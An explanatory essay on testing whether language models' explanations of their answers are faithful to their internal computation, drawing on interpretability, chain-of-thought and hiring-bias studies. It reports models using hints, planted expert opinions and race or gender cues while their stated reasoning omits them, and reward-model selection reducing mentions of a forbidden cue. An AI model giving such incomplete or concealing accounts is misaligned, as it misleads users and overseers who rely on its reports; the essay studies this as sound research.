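# Checking a language model's stated reasons against its internal activity

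## Why a model's own explanation needs checking

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to a prompt, and it will readily explain its own answers. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested one such explanation in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, for the sum of 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens, which is the method schools teach. The researchers had also traced the computation that produced the 95, and found that the model had used a different method.

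The sum was right, and the reply explained correctly how to add, but it didn't describe what the model had done. How can anyone find out whether a model's explanation of an answer describes the process that produced it?

Stated reasoning is any account a model gives in words of why it produced an output. It is very easy to obtain, but checking it means comparing it with the very large amount of arithmetic the model performs, and that comparison makes little sense without a rough idea of how the arithmetic is organised.

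### From the prompt to the next word

Models like Claude learn their own strategies from large amounts of data. Nobody programmed a method of addition into Claude, for example. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that these learned strategies are inscrutable even to the developers. Developers do design the structure in which the learning happens, which for today's chat assistants is nearly always a transformer.

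Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku which sport Michael Jordan plays. The model cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or special characters, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, describes the lists as a shared channel, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and writes to.

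Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions. At every position it computes a weight for each position it can look back to, and it brings over more from those with high weights, which is how the position of "Jordan" can come to hold something about "Michael". The other part, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately, and much of the model's factual knowledge seems to enter there, such as which sport goes with which name. Both parts add their output to the list and leave the earlier contents in the sum. After layer $\ell$ the stream therefore holds

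$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the list the model started with and the other terms are what the two parts of layer $k$ added. (The formula leaves out some rescaling.)

A model's activations at a given layer and position are the numbers it computes there. After the last layer, the model converts the activations at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. The software picks the most likely token or draws one at random, weighted by the probabilities. It adds that token to the text and repeats the process for the next one.

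A single number in an activation rarely means anything by itself, because most individual neurons respond to several unrelated things. Researchers instead look for features, which are directions or units in the activations that tend to respond to one recognisable concept. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives a toy example of a model with three neurons, where the average activation over many texts about cats is [0.8, 0, 0.35]. This average is called the cat direction. Multiplying it entry by entry with a new activation and adding up the products measures how much "cat" the new activation contains. An activation of [0.9, 0.1, 0.4] scores 0.86, while [0, 0.9, 0.1] scores 0.035. Real models have thousands of dimensions and probably hold many more features than dimensions.

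The labels people give features deserve some suspicion. According to Astral Codex Ten, a feature labeled "God" might respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text, or to text with no visible connection to religion. Partly for this reason, Barez and colleagues ask that a feature match the concept and also that strengthening or suppressing the feature change what the model does.

### Attribution and internal association

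An attribution is a number that measures how much one input word or internal feature contributed to a chosen output. If the output is "Basketball", we would expect a high attribution for "Jordan" and a low one for "does". Barez and colleagues point out that input attribution indicates which parts of the input mattered, but not how the model used them.

An internal association is a piece of what lies between. It is a link by which one concept active inside the model makes another concept, or an output word, more or less likely. The Jordan question contains one that few people would guess. Lindsey and colleagues found a group of "can't answer" features in Haiku that seem to be active by default whenever a user puts a question to it. Features for Michael Jordan activate features for known people and known answers, and these in turn inhibit the "can't answer" group, which clears the way for the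 name of a sport. When the researchers asked about a Michael Batkin instead, nothing suppressed the group and the reply opened with an apology. Neither question contains any word for "known" or "can't answer", so a list of attributions for the words of the prompt would have missed the link altogether. (The researchers think that they found only part of this mechanism.)

### Faithful and plausible explanations

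*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two qualities that earlier work often conflated. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Haiku's account of carrying the 1 is very plausible but unfaithful.

Their example of the danger is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual grounds. A convincing but wrong explanation may be the worst case, because an unconvincing one might at least put the judge on guard.

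Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human opinion cannot measure faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation would not need it. Showing that users work better with explanations does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with this tool, since sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers, but the highlights would have no connection with how the model reached those answers.

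They also warn against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so there will always be inputs on which it doesn't match the model, and a determined critic will find them. It is more useful to ask how faithful a kind of explanation is, for which tasks and which inputs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), on a newer method that turns activations into text, takes the same view and insists that a check must be able to refute the explanation.

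One can object that "why did you say that?" seldom asks for a mechanism, as *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) argues. People don't answer it by reporting on their neurons; they give reasons that, if true, make sense of what they said. That seems right for 36 + 59, since anyone can confirm the 95 by carrying the 1, however the model computed it. It seems wrong for the judge, who needs to know which considerations affected this prediction and will affect the next one. A faithful explanation can also be an ordinary reason, such as "I chose B because the prompt said an expert had chosen B", which is still true or false of the computation.

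### Three kinds of stated reasoning

How stated reasoning can fail depends on when the model writes it and what it is about.

A chain of thought is the step-by-step text that a model writes before its final answer. Since every token becomes input for the tokens after it, a chain of thought can cause the answer. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, note that it often improves performance and that strong performance may depend on it. But the steps can also have no effect, if the prompt had already settled the answer, or they can contribute to the answer while omitting something else that contributed. Ferreira and colleagues produced this kind of omission with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. They gave it algebra problems along with a "math book" that contained the solution, and an instruction not to use the solutions. Accuracy was 18.1 percentage points higher with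 the right solution in the book than with an unrelated one, but the share of chains of thought that mentioned using the book's solutions differed by only 1.6 points.

An explanation that a model writes after its answer cannot have caused that answer. Eftekharizadeh (2026) stresses in *What Would Falsify It?* that the explanation comes from a separate computation, which runs on a text that now includes the answer. Attention could reach back to the activations that drove the choice, but this isn't guaranteed. The model may instead infer a likely reason from the question and the answer, as a stranger reading the transcript would. Eftekharizadeh added a sentence to multiple-choice questions stating that a domain expert had concluded in favour of a particular wrong option. This raised the rate at which three small models chose that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked to explain their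 choices, three of the four models in the study credited the expert in at most 1.8 percent of items, and the fourth did so in 6.4 percent. These explanations were clearly incomplete, but the transcripts can't show whether the later computation had access to the cue, because the cue might have shaped an explanation without appearing in it.

A self-report is a statement about the model's own internal state, such as "I was unsure" or "that question made me nervous". *Position* (2026), a paper on training models to describe themselves, lists uncertainty and internal mechanisms as separate things that a model can describe. A self-report can mislead even when there is no omitted cue to find, because the state may have been absent, or present without affecting the wording it supposedly explains. For instance, Haiku's apology about Michael Batkin sounds diffident, but the features that Lindsey and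 colleagues found behind it related to unfamiliar names and missing information. Those features would fit "I did not recognise the name" far better than "I was nervous".

A model often reports a state and offers a cause for it in the same sentence, as in "I hesitated because the question was ambiguous." Either part could be wrong while the other is right.

### Why convincing explanations come easily

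During pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of mostly human text. When a sum is followed by the question "how did you get that?", the best prediction is what a person would probably write, such as a description of carrying the 1. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model learns to explain by simulating the explanations in its training data, whereas it learns to add because training adjusts its internal numbers until the sums come out right. These are different processes, and neither ensures that the explanation matches how the model adds.

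In the next stage, companies tune models towards responses that people prefer, which makes the problem worse in some settings. They often use a reward model, a second model that scores each response in place of a human judge. Ferreira and colleagues point out that the reward model, like a human judge, has access only to the text. It can detect that an explanation sounds careful or unbiased, but not whether it matches the computation that produced the response. In the math-book problems, correct responses that openly used the forbidden solution lost points, while correct responses that did not mention it still scored well. When the researchers sampled sixteen responses and kept the highest-scoring one, accuracy rose from 75.2 to 93.6 percent, and mentions of the book's solutions fell from 2.7 to 1.7 percent.

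Their other test gave a less stark result. The model had to choose a pronoun for a person whose occupation the sentence gave, and was told to avoid stereotypes. The same selection raised stereotyped choices from 56.7 to 72.4 percent, but it also raised mentions of the occupation from 23.3 to 30.3 percent. Both tests include an explicit prohibition, so the reward model can give a lower score to an explanation that admits breaking it. The pressure to conceal could be a good deal weaker where the prompt forbids nothing. Still, misleading explanations became less common once the researchers gave the reward model evidence of whether the answer depended on the forbidden cue, which suggests that the lack of this information caused much of the problem.

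Developers could train a model specifically to explain itself faithfully. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) investigates whether a model can learn to describe its own internal workings, and whether it describes them better than a different model would. But a model trained only on human text and scores for its responses has not had this kind of training.

People are not obviously better than models at explaining their own choices. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the right-most to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied that it had mattered when the interviewer raised it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people answer such questions from general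 theories about what would plausibly cause a choice, and are right when the real cause happens to be a plausible one. An explanation that sounds sincere but isn't based on access to the real cause is called a confabulation. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) disputes their interpretation, arguing that position is a cause of the decision process and that introspection should be expected to reveal only the process itself. That may save introspection, but it would not have helped anyone who wanted to know why people favoured the right-hand stockings. The researchers found the position effect by counting choices, not from people's explanations.

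## Turning an explanation into claims that can be tested

Suppose a company uses a language model to screen job applications, and the model rejects someone for lack of experience. It writes: "The role asks for five years of experience and the CV shows two. It was a close call, but we need people who can work unsupervised from the first week. The applicant's name and background played no part." (The company and the applicant are invented.)

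This explanation contains at least five claims, and each leads us to expect something different inside the model. We need to test the claims separately, because some could be true while others are false.

### Five claims in one explanation

One claim in the explanation is that the two years on the CV affected the decision. If so, attribution should be high for that line, and changing "two" to "six" should make an invitation more likely. If the model rejects the six-year version just as often, that is evidence against the claim. This is the easiest claim to check, since anyone can edit a CV and count decisions without access to the activations. The edit also has to change the employment dates, because the model may rely on them if they still add up to two years.

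The model's explanation also implies an intermediate step, in which it compared the applicant's two years with the required five and found a shortfall. This could be false even if the two years mattered, because the model might just associate "two years" with junior staff. If it made the comparison, we would expect a feature for something like "falls short of the requirement" that responds to both numbers and makes rejection more likely. This feature should be inactive when the role asks for only one year. If the model rejects two-year applicants whatever the role requires, it isn't making the comparison. Researchers can look for the step with an attribution graph, a diagram that traces features and their contributions back from an output word. They can then test it with an intervention, a deliberate change to an activation. Suppressing the "falls short" feature should make rejection less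 likely.

Finding people who can work unsupervised is a goal, and a single decision reveals very little about a goal. If the model is pursuing this one, it should favour other signs of independence, such as two years of running a business alone. If only the number of years makes a difference, that counts against the claim. Researchers can also train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a label from activations, but training needs examples with known labels. Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that this works for belief-like states, where researchers can check the facts of the situation, but that it isn't obvious how to extend it to goals without independent information about what the goals are.

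"It was a close call" is a self-report of uncertainty. If the report is accurate, "yes" and "no" should have similar probabilities just before the decision, and small improvements to the CV should change the answer. A 99.9 percent probability of "no" would count against the claim, although the model could still represent the applicant's suitability as doubtful. Researchers can test for that representation with a probe or a feature for uncertainty. If the uncertainty also explains the hedged wording, suppressing its representation should make the wording firmer.

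The last claim is that the name and background did not matter. No single test can confirm this, so testers need to compare many pairs of CVs that differ only in the name, and decide beforehand how far apart the invitation rates may be. One reliable difference larger than that refutes the claim. Looking for the applicant's gender in the activations can't settle the claim either way. If the gender is there, the model may have inferred it without using it. If a probe fails to find it, it may still be there. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) warns that a probe's failure to train is not evidence that the information is absent.

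### Rival causes

If raising the two years to six leads to an invitation, the stated reason has passed a test, but other causes may have contributed. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested for such causes by varying the race and gender signalled by real CVs and comparing how often models recommended an interview. With simple prompts, the differences were small. When the prompt included realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent, interview rates differed by up to 12 percent, in favour of Black and female candidates. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when only the demographic signal changed, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender in these cases.

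Hiding the names would not have solved the problem. Karvonen and Marks also took anonymous CVs and added membership of an alumni network, either at a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or at a mainly White one (Georgetown or Emory). Several models favoured the historically Black colleges. But a college indicates prestige and region as well as race, so this result alone doesn't identify the cause. The researchers therefore found directions for race and gender using a separate synthetic dataset, and neutralised them by moving the activations to the midpoint between the two groups. This removed most of the preference for the historically Black colleges, which would be surprising if the cause had been prestige. (They did this in open models and read the reasoning of commercial ones, so the two findings don't concern the same models.)

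The table applies the same approach to the invented applicant. Each row gives the predictions for one cause, assuming it is the only one.

| Possible cause of the rejection | Edit that should change the decision | Edit that should make no difference | What to expect inside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little experience, as stated | Six years on the CV, or a role that asks for one | A different name | Suppressing the "falls short" feature makes an invitation more likely |
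| Race or gender inferred from the name | A different name | Six years on the CV | Neutralising the race and gender directions removes the effect of the name |
| Race inferred from the college | An equally prestigious college with a different student body | A more prestigious college with a similar student body | Neutralising the race direction removes the effect of the college |
| Prestige of the college | A more prestigious college with a similar student body | An equally prestigious college with a different student body | Neutralising the race direction leaves the effect of the college in place |
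| Missing phrases from the job advertisement | The phrases added, still with two years | Six years on the CV, described in other words | Features for the phrases affect the decision, and features for amounts of experience do not |

More than one of these could be true. A difference of 12 percent in interview rates leaves most decisions the same regardless of the name. The applicant's short experience could have made the case borderline, and the name could have decided it. The stated reason would then be true but incomplete.

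### Fixing the prediction in advance

A prediction such as "the name matters" is too loose, because a difference in either direction would seem to confirm it. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) compared 14 models on 24,024 paired postings each and found that the direction of hiring bias had reversed across model generations. Some models favoured Black-coded names by 0.4 to 3.0 percentage points. A researcher who had predicted bias against Black applicants in those models should have to report that the prediction failed and that the names had the opposite effect.

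Researchers have even more freedom when they label features. Suppose a researcher sees that a feature pushes towards rejection, then reads the texts that activate it. They mention interns, first jobs and recent graduates, so "inexperienced" seems a natural label. If the feature had pushed towards an invitation, the same texts might have suggested "eager to learn". The researcher should therefore choose the label using other texts, before checking the feature's effect on the decision. Even then, *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) cautions that a supposed feature may be only a correlated direction, which doesn't behave like a stable component of the model.

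If we test twenty rival causes at the usual 5 percent significance threshold, we should expect about one false alarm even if none of them matters. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), which automates the search for unmentioned causes in hiring, loan and admission decisions, uses a Bonferroni correction to address this. The correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of twenty tests would have to meet a threshold of 0.25 percent.

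The same problem arises in other sciences. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) describes how flexible choices about exclusions, stopping points and outcome measures can produce significant results from weak evidence. Preregistration, in which researchers publicly commit to their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data, limits those choices. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues for preregistration in interpretability because researchers cannot quietly replace a claim with a weaker one if it misses a numerical threshold set beforehand. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026), a study of features in Google's Gemma, fixed in advance the hypotheses, the decision rule and how large an effect had to be to matter.

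A plan also needs a rule for predictions that can't be tested because a measurement tool doesn't work. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) lists every registered prediction as passed, failed or unscoreable, and never changes an unscoreable one to a pass or a failure. If a gender probe failed to train, any prediction that depended on it would be unscoreable.

### Decoded, used, and used as stated

Evidence for a claim about the inside of a model can reach three levels. The lowest level shows that information can be decoded from the activations. For example, a probe can recover how many years of experience a CV shows. The next level shows that the model uses this information, because changing it inside the model changes the decision. The highest level shows that the model uses it in the way stated. A model might treat two years of experience as a sign of youth and reject young people. The two years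 would affect the decision, but the explanation would still be misleading. Testing the model on the CV of a forty-five-year-old with two years of relevant experience would help to show whether it is responding to experience or to age, and so would suppressing features for age.

Reaching the lowest level is often so easy that it is weak evidence. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) found that, in one model, a probe on the full activations could tell the tasks apart at every layer, though only a small part of the network had a causal effect. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compared the features that a probe weighted most with the features that the model's output was sensitive to, and found only a weak overlap. The features that only the probe relied on mostly affected the probe's own reading, and removing them flipped the output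 substantially less often than removing the same number of features from the overlap.

According to *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, a probe that predicts the final answer halfway through a chain of thought may only be detecting an option that the model is about to mention. An early correct prediction therefore doesn't show by itself that the model has already decided.

### The standard in *What Would Falsify It?*

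In September 2026, Eftekharizadeh proposed a standard for establishing that a model uses a piece of information and tested it on the questions with the planted expert opinion. The prompt names the expert's wrong option as the model's answer and then asks why the model chose it. A second version is identical except that the expert favours a different wrong option. The experiments test whether the computation behind the explanation depends on which option the expert named.

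Under the standard, every favourable result needs its own control. The control should go through the same procedure as the real test and match it in whatever else could produce the effect, but contain no information about the expert's choice. Only the excess over the control counts:

$$\text{specificity} = \Delta(I_C) - \Delta(I_0)$$

Here $I_C$ is the intervention on the expert's choice and $I_0$ is the control. $\Delta$ measures how far an intervention moves the model's prediction for the first word of the explanation. It equals 1 if the intervention moves the prediction as far as changing the expert's choice in the prompt does. Because no control matches the intervention perfectly, researchers must also report the differences, such as the size of the edit.

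Eftekharizadeh applied this to three common kinds of evidence, including attribution to the model's components. In earlier work with a different cue, 24 of 476 components recovered 91 percent of the cue's effect on the answer, 2.85 times as much as randomly chosen components of the same type from the same layers. For the explanation, the ratio was first 2.42 but fell to 1.85 on a separate set of questions, below the required 2. A component that matters for fluent text in general can score well here without carrying the expert's choice.

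Copying activations from the computation of the answer into the computation of the explanation moved the prediction by 0.194, but almost none of this effect depended on the expert's choice. Activations from a run in which the expert had named the other option moved the prediction by 0.189. Eftekharizadeh traced the effect to misaligned token positions. After the correction, the difference between the two effects was −0.0017, with an interval from −0.041 to 0.022.

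For the main test, Eftekharizadeh fitted a direction in the model's activations to track which option the expert had named. He or she then either erased the part of the activation along this direction or replaced it with the value from the other version of the prompt. One control was a random direction with statistics typical of the model's activations. The other was fitted the same way as the real direction, but with the labels for the expert's choice scrambled. For the test to pass, the real direction's effect had to be distinguishable from zero. The control's effect had to be less than half as large, even at the upper end of its 95 percent interval, and within 0.10 of zero.

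| Model | Accuracy of decoding ($R^2$, where 1 is perfect) | Effect of erasing, as a percentage of really changing the cue | Effect of replacing, on the same scale | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.94 | 0.00 | −0.02 | No detectable effect |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.01 | Replacing has a detectable but negligible effect; fails |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.95 | 0.28 | 0.00 | Scrambled labels reproduce most of the effect; fails |
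| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.94 | −0.06 | 0.05 | Passes on replacing, with unequal edits |

The expert's choice was easy to decode in all four models, but intervening on it had almost no effect. In Llama-3.2-3B, the direction fitted to the expert's choice had a larger effect than the random control in all three repetitions, but directions fitted to scrambled labels produced 61 to 76 percent of that effect with edits of about the same size. With only the random control, a researcher might well have concluded that the explanation used the expert's opinion.

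The only passing result, in Llama-3.2-1B, is hard to interpret. The real edits were about three times as large as the scrambled-label edits and twelve times as large as the random ones, and size alone might account for the whole difference in effect. Changing the expert's choice also changed whether the expert agreed with the answer, so the model could have been responding to the disagreement. The standard also sets no minimum for the effect of the real edits, which here was about 0.05% of the effect of actually changing the cue.

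Results from the same model show why the plan has to be set before the final analysis. Eftekharizadeh reserved 202 of the 2,116 questions for building the tests, 298 for settling the remaining choices, and the rest for one final analysis. On the 298 questions, erasing the direction in Llama-3.2-1B had an effect of 0.0018, which was distinguishable from zero. In the final analysis, the effect was −0.0006, which was not.

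Failing this standard means only that a claim has not been established. The main test changed one direction at one position, in an early layer where the expert's choice was easiest to decode. The model may well use the information elsewhere, so the study is much better evidence about the tests than about whether explanations draw on the real cause.

### Why an active concept settles little

Even if a better test showed the screening model using a feature for "inexperienced", it would still be unclear what the model represents about inexperience. Chalmers approaches this through propositional attitudes, such as believing, wanting or supposing, which are directed at something that can be true or false. The concepts "kill" and "humans" can be active in a system that represents *kill humans* and also in one that represents *don't kill humans*. Even knowing the full proposition wouldn't tell us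 which attitude the system has toward it. A system might represent that members of some group are often denied loans because it believes this happens, or because it has this as a goal.

In the job example, "inexperienced" could be active because the model represents the applicant as inexperienced, because it represents the applicant as *not* inexperienced, or because the advertisement warns inexperienced people not to apply. Only one of these possibilities fits the explanation.

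Some methods can detect more than single concepts. Chalmers describes work on a network trained to play the board game Othello, in which probes could read from the activations whether a given square held a black tile. When the researchers edited the activations so that the tile counted as white, the network made moves that suited a white tile there. The state therefore carries information about the board and the network uses that information, which are two conditions that theories of mental content often include. Other researchers have built probes that detect which concepts are linked, for instance that Greg is linked with living in Italy. A probe of this kind might one day show whether "inexperienced" is attached to the applicant or to the people in the advertisement.

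Sparse autoencoders break a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. These features are mostly concepts, but Chalmers notes that some may not be. For example, a feature that researchers labelled "sycophancy" is active when the model flatters the user, which a system could do without having any concept of flattery.

Even if a language model has no beliefs or goals in the full sense, Chalmers suggests weaker notions that don't require a mind. A thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims for 70, and in that sense we can ask what a screening model aims for. The model's stated goal was to find people who can work unsupervised. An active feature for "independence" would fit that goal, but the feature could also be active merely because the word appears in the job advertisement. If the model has the goal, it should still favour independent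 applicants when the feature's other causes are removed, for instance when the advertisement describes a job that plainly requires independence but no longer mentions it.

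## Checking claims about which parts of the prompt mattered

The simplest way to check whether part of a prompt mattered is to change or remove it and see whether the answer changes, as with the edited CVs.

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, give an exact version of the test. They ask a model the same question with and without a hint, such as a user's guess at the answer, and define reliance on the hint as

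$$Y = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat{y}_{\text{hint}} \neq \hat{y}_{\text{plain}} \text{ and } \hat{y}_{\text{hint}} = y_{\text{hint}} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\hat{y}_{\text{hint}}$ and $\hat{y}_{\text{plain}}$ are the model's answers with and without the hint, and $y_{\text{hint}}$ is the answer the hint suggests. The answer has to change, because if the model would have answered 1020 anyway, the hint wasn't necessary. It also has to change to the suggested answer, because a hint can affect the model in ways other than supplying the answer. For example, one of their models got 55.5 percent of a set of school maths problems right, but only 30.7 percent once the prompt contained a hint with the correct answer.

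A model can still meet both conditions by chance, because almost any added sentence might tip a close decision towards the hinted option. This test therefore also needs a control, such as an irrelevant edit.

### Hints that models use without mentioning

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) applied this kind of test to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes the design. Chen's team added one of six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions from two benchmarks, MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science). The hints were someone's opinion, an answer the model had supposedly given before, a visual pattern, metadata containing the answer, code from a grading program, and an answer obtained through unauthorised access to a system. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned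 it in its chain of thought 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 percent of the time. The chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it.

These percentages cover only the answers that a hint influenced, so they don't measure how often Claude 3.7 Sonnet is wrong about its reasoning in general.

The method goes back to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who suggested an answer in the prompt or arranged the worked examples so that the right answer was always A. The models' answers shifted accordingly, but their chains of thought gave other reasons. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, object that a model may not recognise such a pattern, in which case we shouldn't expect the model to mention it. This is a fair defence against a charge of concealment, but the explanation still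 omits the cause, as did the explanations given by Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, who had no idea that an item's position affected their choice.

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, edited the chain of thought instead of the question. The chain is part of the text a model reads when it gives its final answer, so the same logic applies. In one problem, 30 percent of a population own a television and 24 percent of those own at least four. The model correctly multiplied these to get 7.2 percent. The researchers then changed the 24 to 20 in the chain and let the model continue. It calculated 6 percent, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67 percent, so in this case its answer depended on the written steps.

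They also cut chains short, reworded them, and replaced them with dots. Having the chain changed the answer more than 60 percent of the time on a set of algebra problems, but less than 10 percent of the time on three sets of school science questions. Dots did not improve accuracy and rewording made little difference, so the benefit of a chain seems to come from its content, not from extra computing time or a code hidden in the phrasing. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 175 billion parameters changed its answer less often than one with 13 billion, perhaps because it could already answer more of the questions without a chain.

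If the answer stays the same after these edits, the explanation may still be true, because the model may have taken the same steps internally while reading the question. Lanham and colleagues had no independent way to check this, and they list it as a key limitation.

### Results on newer models

In 2026, Young repeated the hint experiment on 12 reasoning models with public weights. The models switched to the hinted wrong option in 10,276 runs, and their chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of these. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was only weakly related to model size. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8 percent, almost twice the figure from Chen and colleagues.

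Part of the gap may come from Young's more explicit hints, but how acknowledgement is judged also matters. Young used two methods. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the chain depended on the hint to reach its answer. The other counted any chain containing certain keywords, such as "professor", as acknowledging the hint, and passed the rest to a panel of three models.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
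|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata with the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading program's expected answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorised access to the answers | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The methods also rank the hints and the models differently. The professor's opinion is the hint that models acknowledged second least often according to Claude, but most often according to the keywords and panel. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B comes seventh of the 12 models by one method and first by the other. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) concludes that a figure such as 39 percent is not an objective property of a model. It seems best to read such a rate as a result for one model, one set of hints and one judge.

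Someone who reads only a model's final reply learns much less about the hint than someone who also reads the chain of thought. A rough keyword count found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 percent of the final replies. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young interprets this gap as suppression, but a short reply would leave out most of the reasoning anyway.

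The blog post *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* reports tests of 11 models from six families. The models followed simple hints without acknowledging them much more often than the baseline rate, but for complex hints, which need some computation to use, the rate was close to the baseline. Following hints and concealing them were also different tendencies. Gemini 3 Flash was the most susceptible to a simple hint but only average at concealing it, while GPT-5.5 concealed the most and was only moderately susceptible.

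### Leaving out a hint and giving a false reason

All these experiments count a chain of thought as unfaithful if it leaves out a hint that changed the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that this confuses an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one. Suppose a professor's hint leads a model to consider option B, and the model then works out an argument for B that contributes to its answer. A chain of thought containing only the argument would be incomplete, but nothing in it would be false.

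To see how much this matters, they gave three small models hints from a professor, from metadata, or from black squares marking the right option in the examples. At least 80 percent of the chains of thought were unfaithful for every model, task and hint, when judged by whether they mentioned the hint. They then tested those chains in other ways.

One test replaces the chain with three dots, and the chain passes if the answer changes. With the professor's hint, roughly 20 to 40 percent of Llama-3.2-3B's chains passed. The pass rates for the other two models mostly stayed below 20 percent.

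Another test adjusts the model's parameters until it has partly unlearned one step of the chain, then has the model answer the question again without a chain. The chain passes if unlearning at least one of its steps changes the answer. For every combination of task and hint, at least half of the testable chains from Llama-3.2-3B passed. Llama-3-8B did about as well except in two combinations, and Gemma-3-4b did consistently worse. So this test reversed most verdicts for some models and far fewer for others. The test is generous because a chain with many steps has many chances to pass, and the unlearning also changed a few percent of the answers to other questions.

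Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many chains for each question and calculated the probability that at least one of $k$ would mention the hint. If $n$ sampled chains led to the hinted answer and $c$ of these mentioned the hint, the estimate for one question is

$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

For Gemma with the professor's hint, the chance that at least one of $k$ chains mentioned the hint approached 90 percent at $k = 16$. Repeated sampling alone could explain this. If each chain independently had a 13 percent chance of mentioning the hint, the probability of at least one mention in sixteen would be $1 - 0.87^{16}$, or about 89 percent. The rise therefore doesn't convincingly support the paper's claim that tight length limits cause many of the omissions, because extra attempts don't give any single chain more room. A user normally reads one chain, and at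 that rate would miss the hint 87 percent of the time. For the metadata and black squares, extra attempts hardly helped.

Their strongest evidence comes from swapping chains between prompts. Let $x$ be the question and $x_h$ the question with the hint, let $c$ and $c_h$ be the chains the model wrote for each, and let $p$ be the probability of the hinted option. The hint's direct effect and its indirect effect, through the chain, are

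$$\text{direct} = \mathbb{E}\left[p(x_h, c) - p(x, c)\right], \qquad \text{indirect} = \mathbb{E}\left[p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over questions. For the indirect effect, the model reads a question with no hint, followed by a chain that it wrote under the hint's influence but that never mentions it. With the professor's hint, such chains made the hinted option detectably more likely for all models and tasks. They were therefore not mere decoration added to a settled answer. But a spurious argument for B can make B more likely just as a sound one can, so a chain may influence the answer and still mislead the reader about why the model was arguing for B in the first place.

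The version published in 2026, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, makes the narrower claim that a missing mention of the hint does not by itself prove that a chain is unfaithful. That seems right. If the name had tipped the decision in the invented job application, an explanation that cited only the two years would be incomplete, but one that said the name played no part would be false. The distinction matters when judging the explanation, but someone auditing the system for discrimination would miss the effect of the name in both cases.

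Omissions may also have an innocent cause. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests that sentences in a chain are mostly there to help the model reach an answer, and mentioning a hint may not help with that. Experiments by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, suggest that chains may still contain enough information for developers to monitor models (*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, 2025).

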